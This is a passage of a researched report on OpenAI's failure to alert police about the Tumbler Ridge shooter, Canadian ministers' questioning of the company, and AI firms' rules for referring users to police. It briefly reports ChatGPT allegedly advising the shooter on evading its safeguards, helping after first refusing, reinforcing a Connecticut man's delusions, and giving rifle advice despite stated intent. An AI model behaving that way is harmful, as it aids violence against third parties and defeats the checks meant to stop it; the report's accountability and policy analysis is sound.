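By June 2025, OpenAI had commented publicly on the Las Vegas bombing and knew about the Florida shooting, and the press had reported, on the day of the Finnish stabbing, that the boy claimed to have used ChatGPT. The leaders who decided that month against calling the RCMP therefore had recent reasons to take a violent user seriously. But the three earlier attacks were little evidence of how likely any particular user was to hurt someone, since ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users at the time, according to Solea.

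### Do chatbots cause violence?

These four cases cannot show that chatbots make violence more common. So many people use ChatGPT that some attackers will have used it even if it has no effect on anyone's behaviour, just as most will have used a search engine. Investigators also examine attackers' chats closely, but they would probably never hear of someone whom a chatbot talked out of an attack. A fair test would have to compare similar people who did and did not use chatbots, which these cases do not allow.

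The attackers had other problems and influences too. The FBI thought Livelsberger probably had post-traumatic stress disorder, the Finnish boy was too ill to be held responsible, and prosecutors allege that Bryant helped Van Rootselaar. *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) examined 171 mass public shootings in the United States from 1999 to 2024 and found consistent patterns in what the attackers did and communicated beforehand. Most of those shootings happened before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so chatbots cannot explain them.

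Counts of recent plots involving AI have a similar weakness, because they would rise as more people used AI for everything, even if the total number of plots stayed the same. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute, found at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, according to its *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*. That count does show that the four cases are not isolated. Everytown for Gun Safety, an American advocacy group, claims that AI tools are making mass shootings worse, according to WFLA Orlando's *AI Report* (2026), but there are too few public cases to establish that.

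They better support two narrower claims, that a chatbot can give someone useful information shortly before an attack and that its safeguards can fail to recognize the person's intent. Follman tested this for Mother Jones in spring 2026 by asking ChatGPT how to keep a common rifle working reliably. It gave detailed advice, and did so again, with encouragement, when he added that he planned to do a lot of shooting in a short time. A sport shooter could have asked the same thing, so such questions are hard to police one at a time.

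Requests for fiction are just as hard to judge. In August 2026, prosecutors in Massachusetts said a teenager charged with murdering his mother and younger brother had used ChatGPT for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family, according to CP24's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026). If they are right, a request for such a story can come from someone dangerous, but the case does not show that most people who make these requests are dangerous.

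The claim that a chatbot changed what someone wanted to do is strongest where it allegedly fed a delusion. In August 2025, a man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother and himself. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs, including that she had tried to poison him. It thus alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his motive, whereas the questions police published from the Las Vegas case were mostly practical. The Connecticut man was already disturbed, though, and the allegation has yet to be proven.

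### What threat assessment practitioners report

Threat assessment practitioners see cases that never become public, including some in which nobody was hurt. Several told Mother Jones in spring 2026 that high-risk cases involving chatbots were increasing, and that some involved products other than ChatGPT. One practitioner, who had psychiatric expertise and had seen about half a dozen such cases, said more people might be vulnerable "than we anticipated".

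Andrea Ringrose, a practitioner in Vancouver, called the pattern "facilitated fixation". She said a vulnerable person looks for validation of their feelings and finds a chatbot that will also help with practical research. Within minutes they can have a plan they could not have put together alone. The practitioner with psychiatric expertise said that getting technical information makes insecure people feel powerful and as if they are "getting away with something", which encourages them to continue. He added that chatbots can be very good at sustaining a delusion because they collect details about a user and reflect the user's thoughts back.

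If this is right, the defence that an answer contained only public information misses part of the harm, because such an answer may still make a user feel capable and understood. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, says in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* that lone attackers used to get support from extremists who contacted them over social media and now get some of it from chatbots, though he does not think chatbots have replaced people. In Tumbler Ridge, Van Rootselaar may have had both kinds of support.

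These accounts deserve weight because the practitioners investigate people's whole lives, not only their chats. But most of them spoke anonymously about confidential cases, so nobody else can check what they saw, and people assessed as possible threats are not typical users. One leading practitioner cautioned that individual cases do not prove that the technology alone can cause violence, since attackers usually have several motives and influences.

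The practitioner who described the half-dozen cases thinks others are going unnoticed because most companies "don't even know to look for them". Mother Jones suggested that chatbots might also make prevention easier. Practitioners have long relied on what they call "leakage", the ways attackers reveal their intentions beforehand. A long conversation with a chatbot can contain a lot of it, though usually only the company can notice it.

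## How Canadian governments questioned OpenAI

Canadian governments could not have known about Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account until OpenAI or its staff told someone. The company met British Columbia officials on the day of the shooting and the day after, and the province says OpenAI did not mention the account at either meeting. Ministers learned from the press on February 20 that OpenAI had banned the account. Over the following weeks they pressed the company for explanations and promises, but they had little power to compel either.

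### The February meetings in British Columbia

*Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented 'horrific' Tumbler Ridge* (Depner, 2026) reports that Rick Glumac, British Columbia's minister of state for artificial intelligence, met with OpenAI to discuss regulation at about 1:30 p.m. on February 10. Police had received the first report from the school about ten minutes earlier and had not yet announced it. Nobody at the meeting could have known who the shooter was, so OpenAI's silence there means little.

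Meghan Sali, Premier Eby's principal secretary, met OpenAI representatives on February 11, a couple of hours after police had named Van Rootselaar. They had arranged the meeting weeks earlier to discuss a possible OpenAI office in Canada. On February 12, OpenAI asked Sali how to contact the RCMP. Officials passed the request to the province's director of policing, who connected the company with the force, according to Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026). The province says OpenAI did not tell any member of the government that it might have evidence about the shootings.

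Officials could have guessed from OpenAI's request for a police contact, two days after the massacre, that the company knew something relevant, but not that it had banned the shooter eight months earlier. Given the date of the request, OpenAI probably first contacted the RCMP on February 12 or soon after.

OpenAI does not appear to have explained publicly why its representatives said nothing on February 11. It has said generally that employees contacted the police after learning of the shooting. "We proactively reached out," a spokesperson said in an AP report that AM 920 The Answer carried under the title *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*.

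There are plausible innocent explanations. The people sent to discuss an office may not have known about another team's ban, and the company may have needed more than a couple of hours to match a name to an account. Even if they did know, the police had more right to a user's private conversations than a premier's aide did. But by February 12, someone at OpenAI evidently knew that the company had information for the police, and the company still asked Eby's office for help without explaining why.

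"The time frame is what makes me angry," Eby said on February 23. Four days later, he acknowledged that OpenAI "did come forward" and had not tried to cover up the matter, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby credits OpenAI for coming clean after mass killings in Tumbler Ridge* (2026). He still called the failure to warn police before the killings a "colossal, horrific mistake". His second response seems fairer, because a call in June 2025 might have saved lives, while coming forward a day sooner after the attack could not have.

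The request also suggests that OpenAI had no established contact at the RCMP. Employees who wanted to warn the RCMP in June 2025 could have phoned any detachment, but they would probably have had to work out whom to call.

### The summons to Ottawa

The day after the Journal's article appeared, Solomon said he was "deeply disturbed" and was seeking answers from OpenAI and other AI companies. Eby (2026) said in a statement that police were seeking orders to preserve any evidence that digital companies held. These orders prevent a company from deleting data but do not require it to hand the data over.

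Some of Solomon's staff met OpenAI officials on Sunday, February 22, according to an AP report in the Star Tribune. On Monday he announced that he had "summoned the senior safety team" from the United States. A Canadian minister has no general power to make a foreign company's staff attend a meeting, and Solomon later described the meeting as held at his request. OpenAI attended on Tuesday evening.

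Solomon brought three other ministers: Sean Fraser (justice), Gary Anandasangaree (public safety) and Marc Miller (culture and identity). Taleeb Noormohamed, a parliamentary secretary, also attended. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, OpenAI sent its head of policy, Chan Park, and six other representatives. Quiroz-Gutierrez named only Park, so it is unclear how many of the seven worked on safety.

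Before the meeting, Solomon said he wanted OpenAI to explain its safety protocols and its thresholds for going to the police, and that he expected it to bring solutions. But CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026) reports that the ministers did not discuss the details of the shooting, because the RCMP was still investigating. So they could ask how OpenAI handled violent users in general, but could not get a full account of why it had not reported this case to the police.

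Their caution was reasonable, since ministers can complicate a criminal case by privately questioning a company about evidence. But it also kept them from using the meeting to answer the question that had prompted it.

Afterwards, Solomon complained that OpenAI had offered no "substantial new safety measures", though it promised to return with "concrete proposals". Taylor reported that Fraser warned that if changes did not come "very quickly, the government's going to be making changes". Prime Minister Mark Carney said the next day that the ministers had not yet briefed him.

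The complaint depends partly on what the ministers counted as "new". O'Leary wrote in her letter two days later that OpenAI had already made its criteria for police referrals more flexible. The ministers may have heard about those changes on Tuesday and been disappointed because they had hoped for something further, or the company's representatives may not have mentioned them, even though they were the company's best answer to the complaint.

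O'Leary also wrote in her letter that OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, which she said the ministers had requested, and would work with the Canadian government and experts on its referral criteria. She promised to examine how open the company could be about its reports to police.

Eby called these commitments "cold comfort for the people of Tumbler Ridge", according to Global News. He said companies could not be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds, especially when they faced no apparent consequences for failing to meet them.

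He did not hold OpenAI solely responsible. If the shooter had never used ChatGPT, he asked, "where were the other opportunities to prevent this from happening?" He said the province had directed Northern Health, the regional health authority, to gather its records for the police and any later public process (Brooke, 2026, *Federal AI minister disappointed with OpenAI*).

### Altman's calls with Solomon and Eby

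Solomon spoke to Altman by video on March 4. His account of the call appears in Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). Two of the promises he announced, a direct contact for the RCMP and better referrals of distressed users to local services, had already been in O'Leary's letter. Three went further:

- OpenAI would apply its new standards to cases it had flagged in the past and report any it had missed to the RCMP.
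- It would give Solomon a report on the systems it was developing to identify high-risk users and people who return after a ban.
- It would assess how to include Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing when it reviewed high-risk Canadian cases.

The promise to check old cases was potentially the most valuable, because the check could reveal a dangerous user whom OpenAI had already banned and forgotten. But the evidence for that promise came from Solomon. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a company spokesperson, when asked about the call, described other steps and did not specifically confirm that one.

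Some reports also made the promise about experts sound firmer than Solomon's statement did. CBC News' *OpenAI CEO expressed 'horror and responsibility' over ChatGPT's ties to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reported that Altman had agreed to let Canadian experts into OpenAI's safety office to help evaluate future threats. According to the statement, however, OpenAI had agreed only to assess how it might include them, which did not commit it to admitting anyone.

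Solomon said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal research body, for technical advice. Global News said the institute would examine the company's "model", while BetaKit said it would examine the promised report. A written description of OpenAI's detection systems would be much easier to examine than a model, but it would show only what the company chose to include.

Altman and Eby had their call the next day. Darryl Krakowka, the mayor of Tumbler Ridge, joined them and described speaking every morning to families whose children had died. The Canadian Press reported that Altman agreed to apologize to the town and to let Krakowka help with the wording so that it would not retraumatize people. OpenAI also agreed to work with the province on recommendations for federal rules about reporting dangerous users.

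Eby found Altman "responsive", but said that serious questions remained about the shooter's guns and the province's own mental health system. Larry Neufeld, the opposition legislator who represents Tumbler Ridge, thought the mental health system was the "root cause" and worried that attention to AI was distracting people from it. His concern has some basis, given how often police and hospitals had dealt with Van Rootselaar. It also suited him, as an opposition politician, to stress the provincial government's part in the case, and Eby to stress OpenAI's.

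### The apology

The letter appeared about seven weeks later in the local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines. Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the authorities. He acknowledged that "words can never be enough" but said an apology was necessary to recognize the town's "irreversible loss". He said he would keep working with Krakowka, Eby and all levels of government to prevent anything similar.

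On April 24, Eby replied on X that the apology was "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient for the devastation done to the families". In March, he had similarly reported that everyone on the call recognized an apology would be "nowhere near sufficient".

Altman's apology directly addressed OpenAI's most disputed decision instead of only expressing general sympathy. But the passages that Quiroz-Gutierrez and DW (2026) quoted did not explain how the company reached that decision, and an OpenAI spokesperson would not comment beyond the letter. Families sued in California five days after Eby's reply.

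### Hearings, inquests and privacy investigations

Several Canadian bodies could question OpenAI more formally than ministers had. Their progress by early December 2026 was limited.

| Process | Subject | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons ethics committee | AI and its regulation in general | No known testimony from OpenAI about the shooting |
| Joint investigation by four privacy commissioners | Personal information used to develop and run ChatGPT | Finished in May |
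| B.C. privacy commissioner's order | Documents about the Tumbler Ridge case | OpenAI is challenging it |
| Coroner's inquest | Mental health care, guns, and how AI companies share information with police | Announced in March; no date known |
| Public inquiry | Whatever questions remain | None known |

The ethics committee had begun studying AI before the shooting. Solomon appeared before it on February 5, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026), when he knew nothing of Van Rootselaar's account. Because the study was already under way when the case became public, the apparent absence of testimony from OpenAI is more notable. Company officials answered ministers in private, so outsiders know about those exchanges mainly from what each side chose to report.

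The joint privacy investigation began with a complaint in 2023 and was not an inquiry into the shooting, although its findings came out three months after the attack. The federal commissioner and the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta concluded that OpenAI's original training of ChatGPT had broken Canadian privacy laws. They found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information, some of it sensitive, and had not dealt properly with consent. The federal commissioner called the complaint well founded but "conditionally resolved", because OpenAI had agreed to further changes that his office would monitor (Dufresne, 2026, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*).

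That investigation shows what a regulator with legal authority can obtain from OpenAI, although it did not consider whether the company should have called the police. It took three years and produced detailed findings and commitments with continuing oversight, neither of which the ministers got. OpenAI's lack of a Canadian office may be one difficulty, since the federal commissioner has said that not having one makes foreign technology companies hard to investigate.

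British Columbia's privacy commissioner has pursued the Tumbler Ridge case more directly, by ordering OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI's challenge to that order, disclosed on October 30, suggests that its willingness to talk to governments has limits. The company agreed within days to meet ministers who could not demand records, but it resisted the commissioner, who claimed that power. It may have a good legal objection, and companies facing lawsuits often guard their documents closely.

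The coroner's inquest has the broadest remit. Unlike a meeting with OpenAI alone, it could examine the company, the police and the hospitals together. Dr. Jatinder Baidwan, British Columbia's chief coroner, announced it on March 3 and said it would examine how online platforms, AI companies and police share information. It will also look at how the shooter got her guns and how rural people get mental health care.

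Baidwan acknowledged that he cannot compel OpenAI to take part in the inquest, but he expected most businesses to cooperate because it was in their interest (Depner, 2026, *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge*). That may be too optimistic about OpenAI, which is defending 41 lawsuits, because anything its witnesses said at an inquest could help the plaintiffs. An inquest does not assign fault, though a jury can recommend changes.

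Baidwan said the inquest would not join the backlog of other cases, but he usually waits for the police to finish, and the RCMP investigation was still open in July. The charge against Bryant could delay the inquest further if investigators want to protect evidence for trial.

Opposition politicians wanted a public inquiry as well. Eby kept that option open because he thought an inquest might not cover everything the police had found. Nina Krieger, the province's public safety minister, warned that running several processes at once could retraumatize the families. Holding the inquest first would reduce that risk, but the families would wait longer for answers to any questions it didn't cover.

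### Reactions to the September chat reports

When Mother Jones published its first account of the chat logs on September 24, both governments reacted as if much of it was new to them. Niki Sharma, B.C.'s attorney general, said she was shocked (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*). The province had sued OpenAI three days earlier, alleging that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

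Solomon's office said he had not previously known of the specific conversations. It said the article raised serious questions about how OpenAI had responded to warning signs, and that it was too early to call the company's new measures sufficient, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister not aware of specifics* (2026).

That was almost seven months after Solomon announced the promises from his call with Altman. He had negotiated them without knowing what ChatGPT had reportedly told the shooter, so they dealt mostly with detecting and reporting dangerous users. The reported advice on evading ChatGPT's safeguards raised different questions, such as how often the chatbot helps users after first refusing.

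OpenAI bears some responsibility for that gap. BetaKit reported in March that the company had not shared the conversations with the Canadian government. But the ministers had also chosen not to discuss the case while police were investigating, and the RCMP probably had the logs by then. It would have been improper for police to share evidence with politicians merely to satisfy the politicians' curiosity. Solomon could still have asked OpenAI for a general account of how ChatGPT had responded, but it is not known whether he did.

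### What the questioning achieved

The most important fact to emerge was that the shooter had a second account. OpenAI had already told police about it, but the public learned of it from O'Leary's letter, which she wrote because of the Ottawa meeting. The letter also conceded that OpenAI would refer the first account to police if it came up today. Without pressure from ministers, the company might not have made either point public.

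Ministers did not establish who had decided against a referral, what the reviewers had written, or exactly when OpenAI changed its rules. The company would not tell Global News the date either.

The promises were useful but incomplete. The direct contact with the RCMP fixed a practical problem that the February 12 request had exposed. The check of old cases could find users missed under the earlier rules. Ministers deserve less credit for the looser referral criteria, because O'Leary said that change came several months before their meeting. Solomon announced no deadline or penalty for any of the promises.

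Informal pressure was fast. OpenAI's staff came to Ottawa four days after the Journal's article, and Altman spoke to Solomon eight days after that. A formal order might have taken months to enforce against a company in California. But OpenAI could decide which questions to answer, and Canadian privacy law did not require it to report troubling users to the police. The ministers' main leverage was Fraser's threat to legislate, which could work only if OpenAI believed Parliament would act.

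Solomon also planned to question other AI companies, according to *Minister to grill more AI companies over safety protocols after Tumbler Ridge* (Osman, 2026). This was sensible because OpenAI's promises would not bind its competitors.

In March, Eby and Altman agreed to work together on recommendations for federal rules, but it is unclear whether they produced any. By early September, Eby was calling OpenAI's departure from mediation "inexcusable and disgraceful", The Canadian Press reported, and by the end of the month his government had sued the company.

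## When OpenAI and other AI companies now report users to police

Under the rules that O'Leary described to Solomon in February 2026, OpenAI can report a ChatGPT user to police even if the user has not given a target, method or time for a planned attack. O'Leary wrote that the company had already made this change, after working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts on its criteria. OpenAI repeated the rule in a public notice on April 28. The company still requires the danger to be imminent, so its reviewers now have to judge whether an attack is close even when the user has not said when it will happen.

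### The old and new wording

The table compares OpenAI's August 2025 post with the two later texts.

| | August 2025 post | O'Leary's letter, February 2026 | Notice of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the case | "a small team trained on our usage policies" | Human reviewers, with mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases | "trained personnel", with the same kinds of experts on difficult cases |
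| Danger required | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "an imminent and credible risk" | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| Missing details | Not mentioned | The user "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" | The user "may not explicitly discuss" them |
| What OpenAI then does | "may refer it to law enforcement" | Treats the case as "meriting a law enforcement referral" | "we notify law enforcement" |
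| Self-harm | Not referred to police | No rule on police referrals | No rule on police referrals |

The main change is the line on missing details, which is ambiguous. O'Leary could have meant a user who leaves out one of the three details, such as someone who names a school and has a gun but gives no date, or a user who leaves out all three. The second reading would let OpenAI report someone for little more than a general wish to kill. The word "explicitly" in the April notice favours a reading between these, in which reviewers can work out some of the details from context.

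Both texts also describe the danger in two ways. In the April notice, OpenAI first says it notifies police of an "imminent and credible risk", then says its criteria are flexible because there may be a "potential risk" of such violence. A potential risk sounds weaker than a credible one, so a reviewer with a doubtful case could cite "imminent and credible risk" as a reason not to call the police, or "potential risk" as a reason to call them.

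OpenAI has also not said which signs other than a date, such as a recent gun purchase or rapidly growing anger, would persuade its reviewers that an attack is close.

The experts' role is also unclear. O'Leary wrote that law enforcement experts had helped refine the criteria, but she mentioned only mental health and behavioural experts when describing who helps with individual cases. OpenAI did not answer Mother Jones's questions about who these experts were or how it assessed cases with them. Neither the letter nor the notice identifies who makes the final decision. This omission is important because company leaders may still be able to reject good advice, as they reportedly did in June 2025 when they overruled staff who had recognized the danger.

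The direct contact with Canadian police should make referrals faster, but it does not affect which cases OpenAI refers. O'Leary promised to pass on information "expeditiously" and set no deadline. OpenAI has been more specific about Trusted Contact, a feature it introduced in May 2026 that lets an adult user nominate someone for the company to alert if the user may be at serious risk of self-harm. Cheon and colleagues quote the company's promises that a person will review every alert, that it will try to finish the review in under an hour, and that the alert will contain no chat details. The feature gives OpenAI a gentler option than calling the police, but only for users who have chosen a contact, and OpenAI describes it as a response to self-harm, not to threats against others.

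OpenAI's next safety notice, on October 30, mostly concerned ChatGPT's answers. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it would restrict details of past mass attacks for all users, including the weapons used and comparisons of the harm done. ChatGPT would also answer more cautiously when recent chats showed warning signs of violence. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, adds that ChatGPT may end conversations in which a user is fixated on violence. These measures address some of what Follman reported about Van Rootselaar's second account, such as her questions about past shootings, but they do not settle when OpenAI should tell the police about a user like her.

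### Would OpenAI report the June 2025 account today?

O'Leary's claim that OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account to police is plausible, because some staff reportedly wanted to call them even under the earlier, stricter rules. But the claim also helped OpenAI, because it implied to ministers who were threatening to legislate that the company had already fixed the problem.

Outsiders can't check the claim because neither the June 2025 messages nor the rules that reviewers would apply to them are public. The December 8 release of chat logs may include the messages, unless they are among the weapons conversations that Judge Corley has held back. OpenAI has not published the "structured criteria" that its investigators use in serious cases.

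Even with both, it would be hard to say what reviewers would have done, because everyone at OpenAI now knows that this user killed eight people, which makes it easy to find a reason to report her. A fairer test would have reviewers who don't know what any of the users went on to do read her messages among other flagged conversations, and would count how many other users they wanted to report. The new rules would look like a clear improvement if the reviewers picked her and only a few others. If they also picked thousands of people who never hurt anyone, OpenAI could still truthfully say that it would have reported her, but that would be much weaker evidence that the rules had improved.

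The closest thing to such a test is the review of old cases that Altman reportedly promised Solomon in March, in which OpenAI would apply its new standards to users it had flagged under the old ones. No results are known.

### What is known about the number of referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals from July to September 2026. At that pace, it would make over 800 a year, at least 27 times the 15 to 30 that the Journal reported as typical in the past. Such a large increase almost certainly means that the company has changed its practice as well as its wording.

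But the two figures may not measure the same thing. The older one comes from the Journal's reporting and, as Rijo pointed out, OpenAI gave no earlier figure of its own. "Law enforcement referrals" could cover threats of violence alone or include fraud and other crimes. The total presumably leaves out child sexual abuse material, which US law requires companies to report to a separate national centre. Some of the 200 may be old cases that OpenAI found when it rechecked earlier flags, in which case the normal rate would be lower.

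The 200 users OpenAI referred that quarter were roughly one in every four million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million users. Most users who write something violent will therefore never be referred, though the ratio doesn't show whether OpenAI chose the right ones.

OpenAI has not broken the total down by country, so nobody outside the company and the police knows how many of these cases went to the RCMP. It has also not disclosed how often police visited someone, made an arrest, seized guns or found no danger. Without that information, a rise in referrals could mean that OpenAI is identifying more dangerous people or reporting more harmless ones.

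OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company said the report would address violence prevention and how well its safeguards work. In her February letter, O'Leary had committed OpenAI to working on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". The first figure came eight months after that promise, and the fuller report is due about a year after it.

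Other companies also disclose little about their referrals to police. The legal scholar Theodore Christakis, cited by Cheon and colleagues, found in 2026 that companies largely did not disclose their criteria for referrals, how many they made, or their error rates.

### How six companies' published rules compare

In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues, from two South Korean universities, collected documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. They analysed 27, including privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and reports on government requests. They wanted to know when a company is justified in reporting a private conversation, and how much these companies tell users about when they report one.

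Cheon and colleagues base their approach on "contextual integrity", a theory by the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that passing on information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the information was shared. A patient expects a doctor to tell a nurse about an illness, but not to tell the patient's employer. Cheon and colleagues assume that people write to a chatbot to get a reply, so any other use of the conversation needs a justification. They acknowledge that this is a moral choice, not a finding about what users expect. Someone who gave public safety equal weight from the start would probably accept more referrals.

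They set out eight criteria. A "required" criterion has no exceptions, a "presumptive" one allows narrow exceptions that the company has published in advance, and a "recommended" one adds protection without being essential.

1. Severity (required): the case involves serious harm to someone's life or physical safety.
2. Imminence (presumptive): the harm is about to happen.
3. Target (presumptive): it is apparent which person, place or group is at risk.
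4. Judgement (required): a person reviews the case and relies on facts in the conversation, and the company has published which facts decide a referral.
5. Recipient (recommended): only risks to others go to the police, while self-harm goes to crisis services.
6. Minimal information (required): the company hands over only what is needed and discloses what kinds of information that includes.
7. Later use (recommended): the state separately controls the use of a conversation to punish someone for writing it.
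8. Notice (partly required): the company explains its process beforehand, and ideally tells the user about the referral once the danger has passed.

Much of this comes from American rules on breaking confidences, including California's rules for psychotherapists. Only the California rules require an identifiable or foreseeable victim, so the researchers made a target a presumptive requirement. They added human review and the publication of deciding facts themselves. They argue that a person should be responsible for a referral because it can lead to an arrest that is hard to undo.

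In worked examples of their criteria, the researchers would report a user who threatens to stab a particular person that night with a knife the user has, but not one who writes "I want to kill them" in anger and mentions no means, time or preparation. Their exception for concrete preparations could cover a user who has bought a gun for an attack but has not chosen a date or place.

Three of the researchers then judged the six companies separately. They left out the seventh criterion, which applies to governments, and split the eighth into notice before a referral and notice after it. That made eight judgements for each company and 48 in all. The table gives some of the main results.

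| Company | What its documents let it report or disclose | Only if imminent? | Says a person decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Risk of violence against others | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to people or property; otherwise at its sole discretion | No | No |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury, and crimes against the company, its staff or customers | No | No |
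| Meta | Emergencies, but also fraud, threats to property and suspicious activity | No | No |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety; police not named | No | No |
| xAI | Threats to rights, property or personal safety; police not named | No | No |

By October 2026, OpenAI, which Canadian ministers had criticized for not reporting a user, had published the most detailed rules of the six companies. It was the only one to describe each step from detection to referral. It was also the only one that limited referrals to risks to life or physical safety, and the only one that required the risk to be imminent.

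None of the six companies says which facts decide a case, requires an identifiable target, or promises to tell users afterwards that it has referred them to police. Five of the six say they generally notify users when a government asks for their data, but a person whose conversation a company reports on its own initiative may learn of it only when the police arrive.

OpenAI's good result depends on which of its documents is treated as setting the limit on referrals. Its privacy policy, updated in September 2026, still allows it to share conversations with governments to protect its rights and property, or when it decides "in our sole discretion" that a user has broken its terms. At first, all three evaluators treated that policy as the limit and agreed that OpenAI had not narrowed its referrals. They then adopted a rule that a document specifically about referrals takes priority over a general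 one, judged the affected items again, and all agreed that OpenAI had narrowed its referrals.

OpenAI probably intends to follow the second reading, since the April notice deals directly with violence and the police, but it has left itself free to act on the first. As an easy remedy, Cheon and colleagues suggest that companies add a line to their privacy policies saying that referrals follow the narrower safety notice.

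In the final round, the three evaluators agreed on 41 of the 48 judgements (85%). They agreed about every company on imminence and on whether a person makes the decision. They disagreed on some judgements about severity, advance notice and the information handed over. This is a good level of agreement, but all three co-wrote the paper and followed the same guidelines. They note that this shows they applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines are right.

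They also judged companies' documents, not their practice. A company may handle cases carefully despite having vague rules, or ignore precise ones. In the case of a woman arrested in Florida in September 2026, for example, Anthropic reportedly took some steps that its documents did not promise.

### The Florida arrest

At 5:10 a.m. on September 26, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office immediately. At 1:07 the next morning, she allegedly wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had gotten a new gun that day. The times and quotations are from the arrest report, as relayed by a local outlet and Dellinger (2026) in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*.

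Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages and passed them to human reviewers. According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026), a reviewer judged the threat credible and reported it to law enforcement. Deputies identified the user, went to her home and detained her without incident. A detective from the sheriff's intelligence unit took over the investigation.

The woman is charged with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida with a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Sheriff Carmine Marceno said she had told officers that she used Claude like a "diary". In October, Cheon and colleagues could not confirm that the case had led to an indictment or trial, and no conviction or other outcome appears to have been reported since.

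Anthropic had not confirmed the case by October 5, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), so the account of its review is based on the arrest report. It is unclear whether the company contacted the police after the first message or only after the second, almost 20 hours later. The first message threatened an immediate attack, so reviewers took a serious risk if they saw it promptly and waited. If they saw it only after the second message, the review would have been too slow to stop an attack that morning, even if the system worked as intended.

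It is also unclear which rule Anthropic applied. Dellinger and TechSpot pointed to its exception for emergencies that threaten death or physical injury. Cheon and colleagues read the exception in Anthropic's policy on government requests as covering only cases where the authorities have asked for data. On their reading, Anthropic would have relied on its broader power to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property", or on its right to report users at its own discretion. Any of these rules would have allowed the referral, but users could not have learned from them how alarming a message had to be for Anthropic to report it.

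On the alleged facts, this was an easy case. The messages named a target, threatened immediate violence and mentioned a gun, and a person reviewed them before Anthropic called the police. They would very likely have met even the test OpenAI used in June 2025. The arrest is therefore weak evidence of how a company would treat a less clear case, such as Van Rootselaar's first account.

The criminal charge is harder to justify than the referral. Under Florida Statute 836.10, the sender must have made the threat in a way that lets another person view it. Prosecutors could argue that anything typed into Claude goes to a company whose staff can read it, and that Anthropic discloses in its privacy policy that its systems flag harmful messages. The defence could answer that she was writing to a machine, and that a person read her words only because Anthropic was monitoring them. If the prosecutors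 are right, almost any violent message to a chatbot could count as a threat under the statute, even if the writer meant nobody to read it.

Cheon and colleagues proposed their seventh criterion to address this problem. Anthropic could be right to pass on the messages to prevent a shooting even if the state would be wrong to punish the woman for writing them. Cheon and colleagues suggest that prosecutors should need a judge's separate approval to use a referred conversation to punish its author for the conversation itself, but could still use it as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules. They modelled this on an American law that restricts the use of addiction treatment records against patients.

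Police may see more of these cases. This was at least the third such conversation to reach police since August, according to a report by the technology site Tom's Hardware carried in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). It is unclear whether all three involved Claude. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals in a single quarter, so most referrals evidently never become news.

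## False alarms, privacy and the dispute over mandatory reporting

OpenAI and its competitors write their own rules for reporting users to police. Since the shooting, Premier Eby and others have argued that the law should set those rules. Opponents, including several privacy scholars, expect that a legal duty to report would increase surveillance and produce many false alarms, meaning reports of people who were never going to commit violence.

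### The case for a legal duty

Eby wants a national threshold at which all AI companies must report people who are planning violence, with "clear consequences" for companies that don't, The Canadian Press reported in February. Eby told the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation that "a consistent standard across the country" was the only way to hold the companies accountable, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. He also thought such a standard would protect them from privacy complaints, because they would be "just following the law", paNOW reported. His attorney general, Niki Sharma, agrees that self-regulation isn't working, according to CFJC Today.

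This argument is unusually strong for chatbots, because normally only the company can see what a user has written. When OpenAI decided in June 2025 not to refer the account to police, nobody else was in a position to do so.

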